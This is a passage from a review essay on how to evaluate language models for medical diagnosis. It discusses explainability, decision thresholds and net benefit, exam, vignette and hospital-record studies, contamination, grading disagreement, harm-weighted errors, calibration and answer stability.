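Another reply to London seems stronger to me than either of these: lithium is less of a black box than it looks. Doctors don't know exactly how it steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys clear it, so they take extra care with a patient whose kidneys are failing, even if the trials included no such patients. With this kind of understanding, doctors can extend a result to patients whom nobody tested. Blackman and Veerapen suggest that clinicians can instead compare their patient with the people in the model's training data. That may be possible for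 a classifier, but the companies behind the leading language models do not publish their training data in nearly enough detail, so a clinician can only compare the patient with the people in the tests.

Explanations can also catch an error before it hurts anyone. In one case, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals gave those patients intensive care. London argues that the prediction was correct for the model's task, predicting deaths under usual care, and became dangerous only if someone used it to decide who could do without that care. London is right about the logic, and the case shows why a tool's task needs an exact definition. Still, someone who could see the rule for asthma would have spotted the danger at once, whereas a trial might have found it only after patients had died.

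Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explanations never improves the best achievable accuracy, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, and the best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set. That is true, but the best explainable model could be just as accurate, and developers never find the best possible model anyway. Finding out whether a given explainable model is less accurate than a given opaque one requires testing.

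They conclude overall that the arguments rule out opaque systems that decide alone but allow ones that advise a clinician. The ban rests mainly on a patient's right to understand and challenge a decision. This right matters most when a system distributes scarce care, as *"Just" accuracy?* argues in its case for explanations. If software puts a patient last in the queue for a scan, the patient has a claim to know why. The ban is harder to defend for screening if trials have measured the system's errors and the alternative is no screening.

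Allowing systems to advise clinicians has a weakness too, because it relies on clinicians to catch bad advice. Blackman and Veerapen themselves cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

### Whether written reasoning helps

Unlike most classifiers, a language model will generate reasons for its answer when asked. As the first section explained, these reasons may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer. A similar dispute already exists over software that explains image classifiers' results, for example by colouring the parts of an X-ray that most affected the result.

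*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) sets out the dispute over these explanations and defends them. Critics call them "fool's gold". In one study, the software produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In another, users trusted a system about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one. In favour of the explanations, one study found that radiologists using AI to look for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw coloured maps. They followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also observe that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, and that people rely on them anyway.

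A language model's explanation can be useful without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. If the explanation for a possible brain bleed is that the headache began suddenly and the neck is stiff, a doctor can ask about the onset and examine the neck. The doctor is checking an argument about the patient, so it matters little how the model produced it. The explanation also helps when the doctor and the model disagree. If it shows that the model relied on an old blood result, the doctor can set the answer aside. With only a diagnosis, the doctor would have to choose between the model's answer and their own without knowing the basis for the model's.

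But written reasoning won't show what the model ignored. An argument for migraine can be accurate in every sentence and still omit that the headache began suddenly. A patient at home can check even less of the reasoning and may simply find it persuasive. Written reasoning may make a model safer for users who can check it, but it doesn't settle the debate over opacity. The gain with coloured maps is not evidence that written reasoning has the same effect. To find out, researchers would have to give some users only the answers and others the answers with reasons, then compare how often each group accepts wrong answers.

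### Better than what

In early 2023, researchers led by Andrew Beam of Harvard tested GPT-3 on 48 short descriptions of patients. Scientific American's *Doctor AI Will See You Now* reports that the model included the right diagnosis among its top three 88% of the time, compared with 96% for physicians and 54% for people without medical training. GPT-3 is now very old, but the result shows how one score can support opposite verdicts, since the model did worse than a doctor but far better than a friend with no training.

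*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* found the same pattern in 2025 across many studies, most of which tested models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models. Non-experts were only 0.6 points more accurate, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the plausible range for this difference ran from 14.5 points in the models' favour to 15.7 points in the non-experts' favour, so the studies had not shown that models and non-experts were equally accurate.

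Specialists are even harder to match in their own field. In *Diagnostic Performance of Publicly Available Large Language Models in Corneal Diseases*, also from 2025, four cornea specialists averaged 92.5% on 20 cases, while seven models averaged 61.4%. That average includes Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 30%, but users can choose the best model, GPT-4o, which scored 80%. Each case is worth five percentage points, however, so even the gap between GPT-4o and the specialists is uncertain.

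The right comparator depends on the use. A hospital that wants to replace a specialist's reading should compare the model with specialists. For a family doctor who would otherwise decide alone, the comparison should be between the doctor's decisions with and without the model. Without a chatbot, someone with a rash at midnight would probably use a search engine or wait until morning, so a trial of a chatbot for the public could have the control group use a search engine.

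"Better than nothing" is the easiest standard to meet and to misuse. It is fair when people would otherwise go without care. But if the tool is free and convenient, some people will use it instead of seeing a doctor, and for them the tool should be compared with a doctor. A company that claims to serve people without access to care should therefore find out what its users would otherwise have done.

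### When to act on an uncertain answer

Beating the comparator on accuracy does not settle whether to act on an answer. That depends on the consequences of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a person has the disease, H the harm of acting needlessly and B the benefit of acting rightly, both on the same scale. On average, acting gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger, which happens when

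p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a cancer where a missed diagnosis is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, which makes the threshold 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that someone who would accept treatment at a 5% risk implicitly considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. The threshold reaches 100% only if acting correctly has no benefit, so almost no decision requires certainty. But the rule requires an accurate probability, so a model's stated confidence isn't useful here until someone has checked its calibration.

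Net benefit applies the same idea to a whole group:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

Here n is the number of people and t is the action threshold. The last term equals H ÷ B, so it converts false alarms into the equivalent number of correctly caught cases. Researchers often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis that dates from 2006. It can help when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One ranked men better but had poorer calibration, so it was unclear which model doctors should use.

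The table compares two hypothetical tools that advise people whether to go to an emergency department. Of 1,000 users, 30 have an emergency. Tool A has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and tool B has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The last two columns show net benefit per 1,000 users, first if catching one emergency is worth 50 needless visits and then if it is worth 200.

| | Emergencies caught | Needless visits | Net benefit at 50 | Net benefit at 200 |
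|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 28.5 | 291 | 22.7 | 27.0 |
| Tool B | 24 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| Send everyone | 30 | 970 | 10.6 | 25.2 |
| Send no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tool A catches 4.5 more emergencies than tool B but leads to 242.5 more needless visits, or about 54 for each extra emergency caught. Tool B is therefore slightly better if catching one more emergency justifies at most 50 needless visits, and tool A is clearly better if it justifies 200. Accuracy alone doesn't show this tradeoff. Tool B gives the right advice to about 95% of users and tool A to 71%, but telling everyone to stay at home would be right for 97% and miss every emergency.

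*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* explains that a tool adds value only if it beats treating everyone alike, which is why the last two rows matter. At 200 visits per emergency, tool B fails this test. The action threshold is then about 0.5%, but people tool B tells to stay at home still have a 0.65% chance of an emergency, so they should go too. Above roughly 450 visits per emergency, sending everyone also beats tool A.

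No experiment can determine how many needless visits are acceptable to avoid one missed case of serious illness. A needless visit may take up one person's evening and cost another a day's wages, and in a crowded department it also delays care for someone who is seriously ill. Patients and the people who run the service have to agree on the number.

### What to write down before testing

Anyone who chooses the exchange rate after seeing the results can make either tool win. The maker of tool B will find 50 reasonable, and the maker of tool A will prefer 200. The same is true of the comparator. The people running a test should therefore write down its terms before it starts. For a headache app, the statement might look like this:

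| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| User | A member of the public, with no clinician reading the reply |
| Patients | Adults with a new headache and no recent head injury |
| Action | Go to an emergency department now, or book an ordinary appointment |
| Comparator | The nurse telephone line that these people can already call |
| Tolerable error | At most 5% of emergencies missed and 300 needless emergency visits per 1,000 users |

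The first four items are close to what regulators call the intended use. The fifth determines how large the test must be. Tool A would barely meet the limits in this example, but a test with 30 emergencies could not show that. With 95% sensitivity, the standard error would be four percentage points, so a tool that appeared to miss 5% of emergencies might really miss 12%. Cutting the standard error to one point would take about 475 emergencies and, if 3% of users have one, nearly 16,000 users. If the owner later gives the same app to the nurses on the telephone line, the user and the comparator change, so the app needs a new statement and a new test.

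## Testing the model alone on exams, written cases and real records

The cheapest way to begin is to test the model by itself. Researchers give it cases and score its answers, and no clinician or patient acts on them. Such tests of standalone performance supply much of the published evidence. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 simulated situations and 1,048 data from real patients. Only 19 of the 1,048 were randomised trials.

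At least a quarter of the studies also had a sample of fewer than 30, and a score of 80% on 30 cases has a standard error of seven percentage points. Language models beat humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, but the result depended heavily on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. An overall win rate therefore means little, so this section looks at each kind of test separately, starting with the least realistic.

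### Exam questions

A multiple-choice question summarises a patient's findings and offers a few answers, at least one of which is right. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports the scores of four 2025 models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2% right, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. The differences were not statistically significant. Even on the difficult questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.2%.

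These scores show that the models have the factual knowledge of a medical graduate. They show little else, and a hospital can't use them to choose between models that all score above 95%. The exams also provide a list of possible answers, which a doctor seeing a real patient doesn't have. A model that picks "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) out of five choices might not have suggested it unprompted.

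### Written cases with open answers

Most vignettes have no answer options, so the model must write its own diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind. It mainly tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, so the model was already old when the results came out.

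The researchers first tested o1-preview on 143 diagnostic cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2021. Developers have used this series to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. The model's differential diagnosis included the correct answer in 78.3% of cases. On 70 cases that an earlier study had given to GPT-4, o1-preview named the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. It also outperformed physicians on the 101 cases that had a physician baseline. When asked which test to order next, it chose correctly in 87.5% of cases.

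Other experiments reused cases that physicians had already worked through in earlier studies:

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the reasoning (perfect scores) | 20, in four stages | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| Deciding what to do next (median score) | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosing unpublished cases (median score) | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |

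The first row is less impressive than it looks because the scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning. A model can easily write out every step, while doctors are used to writing brief notes. On the same 20 cases, the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in the first differential diagnosis. By this measure, o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 or either group of physicians. Its lead of about 20 points on the six unpublished cases was also just short of statistical significance. Its lead in deciding what to do next was much larger and clearly significant, but was measured on only five cases.

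In another experiment, the model estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result, in five primary care cases that 553 clinicians had also answered. It did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's. The study's 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, described the model as superhuman in every experiment. The title of the *Science* version omits the word "superhuman", a sensible change given the results on dangerous diagnoses.

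Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in the same month in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They took 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a reference work for clinicians, and gave them in stages to 21 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The models did best on the final diagnosis. On questions about the differential diagnosis, which come early in a case, their failure rates often exceeded 80%. The researchers conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where clinicians would keep several possibilities open.

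The 80% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. The model had to select every option that applied, and a medical student gave credit only if the answer included all the right options and no wrong ones. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, it will get the whole question right only 43% of the time. A differential diagnosis can fail this test by being too long or too short, so the failure rate can't show that the models settled too early. The researchers also left optional reasoning modes switched off, and no physicians answered the same questions.

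Their summary score needs similar care. They plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on a five-cornered chart and divided the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies a₁ to a₅, this works out as

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

A model with the same accuracy in every area scores the square of that accuracy. The top score, 0.78 for Grok 4, therefore corresponds to about 88% accuracy in every area. The formula spreads the models further apart than plain accuracy does, but it ranks them in almost the same order.

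Brodeur and colleagues disagree less with Rao and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the true diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list, while Rao and colleagues checked whether the whole list matched an answer key. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### Graded conversations

People consult chatbots by writing messages, so some tests use conversations instead of vignettes. The model receives a chat up to the user's latest message and writes the next reply. A grader then awards points for each item on a list that the reply covers, such as asking when the pain began or telling the user to call an ambulance. OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known test of this type. Unlike exam questions, it can measure whether a model notices missing information and explains how urgent a problem is.

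Rao and colleagues object that HealthBench and similar tests rely on language models to help produce the cases and the scoring, so it is unclear how realistic the conversations are and whether the scores measure the right thing. The conversation also usually stops after one reply. If the model asks a good question, nobody answers it, so the test can't show whether the model would have used the answer well. In an emergency, a reply that fails to advise calling an ambulance can still score well by earning many minor points, unless the scoring gives more weight to omissions that could cause harm.

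### Complete hospital records

Real records contain abbreviations, gaps and irrelevant details that the writer of a vignette would remove. In their final experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and two senior physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis from the text available at three points in each visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told their source, and could almost never tell whether a list came from a physician or the model. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

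| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

On arrival, o1 was right about 51 patients and the physicians about 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The model's lead was therefore largest when there was least information, which is also when a second opinion could change the most. However, the researchers acknowledge that emergency staff at that point mostly decide how urgently a patient needs care, where to send them and what to do immediately, rather than name the disease. The comparison also included only two physicians, whose scores differed by nine percentage points at admission, so a third might well have matched the model.

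The model may also have failed some groups of patients more than others. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the study does not analyse whether errors were concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. The model made only about 25 errors on arrival, which would have been too few to compare between groups.

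*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from 2025 with the diagnoses that ward doctors had recorded at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, a comparator closer to ordinary care. The models received the patients' notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 of the cases to set the reference standard. Three language models then scored every diagnosis from 1 to 5 on its accuracy, the quality of the differential diagnosis and the safety of acting on it.

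All ten models scored higher than the ward, which had a combined score of 2.50. GPT-5.1 had the highest score, at 3.35, and Claude 4.1 Opus the lowest of the models, at 2.87. The researchers had picked 161 of the cases because the models and the ward disagreed, which could have distorted the result. But on the other 139 cases, which they chose largely at random, the ward scored 2.63 and the models between 2.95 and 3.43. Price made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini came within 5% of the best model at about two US cents per case.

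The comparison still favours the models in some ways. Ward doctors wrote their diagnoses under time pressure, for colleagues rather than for an exam, and often without listing alternatives. The models worked from a complete file that researchers had assembled afterwards. The researchers also left out patients who lacked an essential test, such as a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia, although missing tests are common in crowded public hospitals.

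The file also included the radiologists' reports, so the models did not have to interpret the scans unaided. The researchers first supplied these reports by mistake as images too small to read, then reran every case with readable versions. Readable reports raised the models' scores by about 6% on average, even though the models had the scans both times. The Claude models returned no diagnosis for about a third of patients, mostly because they accepted at most 100 images.

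Depending on the model, 10% to 18% of its diagnoses scored low enough to suggest that acting on them would probably cause major harm, compared with 22% of the ward's diagnoses. A hospital could reasonably conclude that a second opinion from one of these models would catch some of the ward's mistakes, but not that any of them should diagnose patients alone.

### Records revealed step by step

A complete patient file includes the results of tests that someone chose to order. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) left that choice to the model by turning the records of 9,302 emergency patients with chest pain into an interactive exercise. The model starts with the patient's history and the details recorded on arrival. It can then request an examination, blood test, heart tracing or scan, and the software returns the patient's real result and charges a price. The model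 decides when to stop and give a diagnosis, within a limit of 20 steps.

The researchers tested ten models on 400 of the patients. All ten were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the test left out the leading closed models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, graded the answers against the diagnosis at discharge. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, was correct for about half of the patients.

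Of the 400 patients, 139 had a main diagnosis that can kill within hours, such as a heart attack, a clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta. The models missed between 24% and 45% of these diagnoses. Qwen3.8-27B, the most accurate model overall, missed 30%, while the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed the fewest, at 24%. Models with extra medical training did no better than the best general-purpose ones.

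Four emergency physicians in China also attempted the exercise. The table compares them with some of the models on the 307 patients for whom the researchers kept a physician's answer. In this comparison, the models also received images of the heart tracings.

| | Mean score (1–5) | Dangerous diagnoses missed | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.41 | 24.8% | $105 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.21 | 22.4% | $379 |
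| MedGemma-27B | 2.98 | 31.2% | $355 |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.68 | 49.6% | $123 |
| Physicians | 2.70 | 33.6% | $613 |

These figures don't show that the better models are superior to emergency physicians. The four physicians were reading machine-translated records from an American hospital on unfamiliar software, and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50%. Their results do suggest that the exercise is very hard. Some answers depended on information from later in the hospital stay, and a model that ordered a sensible test the hospital had never run received no result but was still charged for it.

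The miss rates also can't predict what would happen in an emergency department. Dangerous diagnoses were about twice as common among the 400 patients as in the full set of records, and the records covered only patients ill enough to be admitted.

The transcripts are better evidence that models settle on a diagnosis too early than the multiple-choice failures in Rao and colleagues' study. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, but the level may still be normal soon after a heart attack begins, so doctors repeat the test. When the models failed to diagnose a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one of the three available troponin results. They also missed clots in the lung because they stopped investigating once a heart attack seemed unlikely. They were right 84% of the time when they ordered the scan that shows such clots and 44% of the time when they didn't.

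Wu and colleagues also gave each model the whole record at once. In 45% of the cases that a model had failed step by step, it failed again with the full record, so better test ordering would not fix every failure.

### Cases the model may already know

A model's training data may include the cases that researchers later use to test it, and the model can then reproduce a published diagnosis without working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders can rarely search the training data to check for it.

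Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by comparing journal cases from before and after October 2023, when o1-preview's main training data ended. The model's list of diagnoses included the right one in 87 of 109 earlier cases (79.8%) and 25 of 34 later ones (73.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few later cases, the true difference could be anything from a drop of about 23 points to a gain of about 10. The comparison makes it unlikely that memorization explains most of the model's score, but it can't rule out a substantial contribution.

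Unpublished cases provide a better check. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished vignettes than on published internal medicine cases, although the two sets may also have differed in difficulty. The six cases on which o1-preview scored 97% had never been public, because their owners kept them back for this purpose. Rao and colleagues' vignettes, by contrast, are freely available online. Seeing them in training should have raised the models' scores, so contamination can't explain why the models did badly on the differential diagnosis.

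Using private hospital records avoids most of the problem of testing models on cases they saw in training. The patients in Johannesburg left hospital between March and October 2025, and researchers had to copy many of their notes from paper, so the models are very unlikely to have trained on those records.

### Cases written with hindsight

Vignette writers, who usually know the diagnosis, tend to leave out findings that led nowhere, which makes a case easier to solve. Hindsight can affect real records too. Wu and colleagues had to take their patients' histories from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. They used a language model to remove anything a doctor could not have known when the patient arrived. The model removed test results from 8,356 of the roughly 9,300 histories and a diagnosis from 4,754. It also sometimes labelled a history clean when a revealing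 sentence remained, so the researchers added a separate automatic check.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured how much well-chosen findings help a model diagnose. The main experiment, from October 2026, used 181 cases that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve with all the information. In one arm, the model had to request evidence one item at a time, and after three requests it was right in 33.1% of cases. In the other, the model first read the complete case without the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh session then diagnosed the patient from the top three alone and was right in 73.5% of cases.

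The gap arose partly because a quarter of the model's requests repeated earlier ones and another 16% matched nothing in the file. But even when both arms had the same number of facts, the facts chosen with hindsight led to the right diagnosis in 63% of cases. Giving the model a menu of possible requests did not help. After twelve requests the gap was smaller but still large, at 52.5% against 77.3%.

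This gap shows how misleading a vignette score can be. GPT-5.5 did less than half as well on the same patients when nobody had selected the evidence for it. The gap is not simply a defect in the model, since doctors also have to choose tests before knowing the results. Their gap might be just as large, but no doctors took part.

Toma and Yusupov argue that written cases also put physicians at a disadvantage, because physicians have to rely on another clinician's summary and can't examine the patient. For this reason, they consider the comparisons between models and physicians scientifically invalid. That goes too far, because a specialist who gives a second opinion from a patient's file has only the file, so a text-based comparison is fair for that use. The objection is much stronger against using the same result to claim that a model could replace the doctor at the bedside.

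### Disagreement about the right answer

The rule for marking an answer can matter more than the choice of model. The same o1-preview answers to the 143 journal cases were right 52% of the time when only the first diagnosis counted, 78.3% when the correct diagnosis could be anywhere on the list, and 97.9% when a close or helpful suggestion was enough. Graders also disagree when they follow the same rule. The two physicians who marked the emergency cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study gave the same score only 54% of the time.

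Using a language model as the grader makes large tests practical but adds another source of error. Wu and colleagues had an emergency physician mark 400 diagnoses from one model and compared the results with two versions of their automatic grader. Accuracy was 58.5% according to the physician, 46% with the first version and 54.8% with the second, whose instructions had been revised to match the physician's marking. A reported accuracy of about 50% is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, even before sampling error. The rate of dangerous misses varied much less, from 27.3% to 29.5%, because all the graders could identify a clearly wrong answer.

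In the Johannesburg study, the automatic graders were about one point stricter than the specialists on the five-point scale. When Bassett and colleagues adjusted the scores to match the specialists' and applied a tougher definition of severe risk, the share of dangerous diagnoses fell below 3% for both the models and the ward.

The specialists may have been wrong too. The researchers took the 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the specialist panels and asked the most senior physicians to decide. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels when measured against the senior physicians' diagnoses, although only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did so convincingly. The senior physicians could see the models' answers, which may have influenced them. The panels were also most likely to have made mistakes in these 20 cases, so they were probably right much more often in the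 other 280. Still, some of the errors counted against a model will be errors in the reference standard.

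## Testing for harmful omissions, false confidence and unstable answers

The scores in the last section mostly treat all wrong answers alike. A model loses the same mark for mistaking a tension headache for a migraine as for mistaking a brain bleed for a migraine. An average score also doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow, or stick to it if the patient disagreed.

### Weighing errors by the harm they could do

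One remedy is to weight errors by severity. Suppose a model loses 1 point for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one. In 100 cases, a model that makes 20 mild errors is 80% accurate and loses 20 points. A model that makes four mild errors and one severe error is 95% accurate but loses 28.

These weights come from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which studied the harm that models' advice could do if a doctor followed it as a complete plan. The researchers chose the weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models. That stability isn't evidence that patients would consider a severe harm 24 times as bad as a mild one.

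The NOHARM test uses 100 real consultations from Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had sent a specialist a written question about a patient. The researchers changed some details to protect privacy and added missing information. They drew up 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means a doctor should avoid it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Scores further from 5 mean worse errors, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians agree that it is.

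In the first version, from December 2025, the researchers tested 31 models. The safest models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst model did so in 22%. Offering every patient only reassurance would have been a severe error in about 29% of cases, so every model did better than reassurance alone by this measure. But the worst models often made several severe errors in the same case, for a total of about 40 across the 100 cases, compared with 29 for reassurance alone.

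A revision from mid-2026 covers 20 models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools did better than the general-purpose models. Doing nothing counted as a severe error in 37% of cases, up from 29% in the earlier version, so the marking had changed. The error rates in the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

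Most severe errors were omissions: 76.6% in the first version and more than 80% in the second. Under-triage, which also occurs in tests of consumer chatbots, is an error of this kind. Omissions are hard for a supervising doctor to catch because the doctor has to think of a missing test unprompted, whereas a dangerous drug is visible in the plan. But the share partly reflects how the researchers built the test, since even a program that picked actions at random would have made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. The automatic grader also often marked advice as missing when the model had only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up.

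The first version also compared the models on 30 of the cases with ten internists, who could search the internet and reference works but not use AI. On a safety score that accounts for severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The best model's score probably slightly overstates its ability, because luck helps determine which of the 31 models ranks first. In the revision, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Their plans were better when AI was available, although many physicians used it little.

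Scores on other tests predict safety poorly. The strongest correlations between the NOHARM safety score and general AI tests were 0.61 and 0.64, which leaves about 60% of the variation in safety scores unexplained. Safety did not correlate significantly with scores on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions.

### Too much testing

A model can avoid omissions by recommending everything, but this exposes patients to needless procedures. NOHARM's first version also measured how well models avoided actions of doubtful value. OpenAI's o3-mini did this best, but it recommended all the important actions in only 28.2% of cases, the lowest share of any model. The safest models and combinations of models fell between the most and least restrained.

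*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 suggested about 19 tests per case across the three diagnoses it had to propose. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, typically suggested three for the same cases in English. Even when GPT-5's tests earned full marks, they always included more than the answer key required.

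Telling a model how to weigh missed cases against false alarms may not work. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families by asking them to classify 768 women's risk of diabetes as high or low from their records. The prompt stated how serious a missed case was relative to a false alarm, using ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 and three different wordings. A model that used this information properly would call more women high-risk as the ratio rose. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed the researchers' checks for this. Newer models may do better, but a hospital that writes "err on the side of caution" into its instructions still has to test whether the model follows them.

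### Confidence and calibration

A hospital might hope to catch bad answers by asking the model how sure it is and sending the doubtful ones to a doctor. This works only if stated confidence tracks accuracy. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gives the formal condition for good calibration, which must hold at every level of confidence p:

P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, and *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), for example, uses ten bins of equal width. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

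ECE = Σ (nᵦ ÷ n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. They all fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.70 − 0.90|, or 0.20. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of those are right, confidence matches accuracy in the second bin. The ECE for all 200 answers then falls to 0.10, even though the answers at 90% confidence are still right only 70% of the time.

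A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores are useful. If the model in the first example had given every answer a confidence score of 70%, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used those scores to find the 30 wrong answers.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis et al., 2026) measured expected calibration error (ECE) on 2,000 medical exam questions from 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but had an ECE of 0.094 because it was overconfident. GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Averaged across models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of the variation between specialties is noise, since each had only 100 questions. With that many questions, even a perfectly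 calibrated model that was always 90% confident would have an ECE of about 0.02 on average.

The results on diagnostic tasks are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models on photographs patients had taken. All three were more confident than their rate of agreement with a panel of dermatologists justified. They also reported almost the same confidence whether the dermatologists had found a case easy or hard, so a rule that referred low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed many of the hard ones.

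Models can also misplace confidence across a whole differential diagnosis. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for giving high probabilities to acceptable diagnoses (0.531 and 0.504), while several open-weight and medical models had negative scores. The models with negative scores often gave a lot of confidence to implausible diagnoses, even when their lists included a plausible one.

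The choice of measure can decide which model looks better. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared a Gemini model and a Claude model on blistering diseases of the mouth. Gemini had the lower ECE, at 0.083 against 0.251, but Claude did better on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). This can happen if a model is nearly always right but understates its confidence. Underconfidence is much less dangerous than overconfidence, but both raise ECE equally.

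### Repeating, rewording and reordering a case

The simplest stability test is to give a model the same case several times in separate sessions. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, did this with 400 real cases from a hospital affiliated with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, using the least random setting. The leading diagnosis was the same in all three runs 95.1% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra, 93.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 92.0% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate was 79.8% for GPT-6.2 Sol, a less capable model of Astra's generation, and 17.8% for the small medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B. Some of the disagreements may be trivial, such as whether a diagnosis of angina also mentions how many vessels are diseased.

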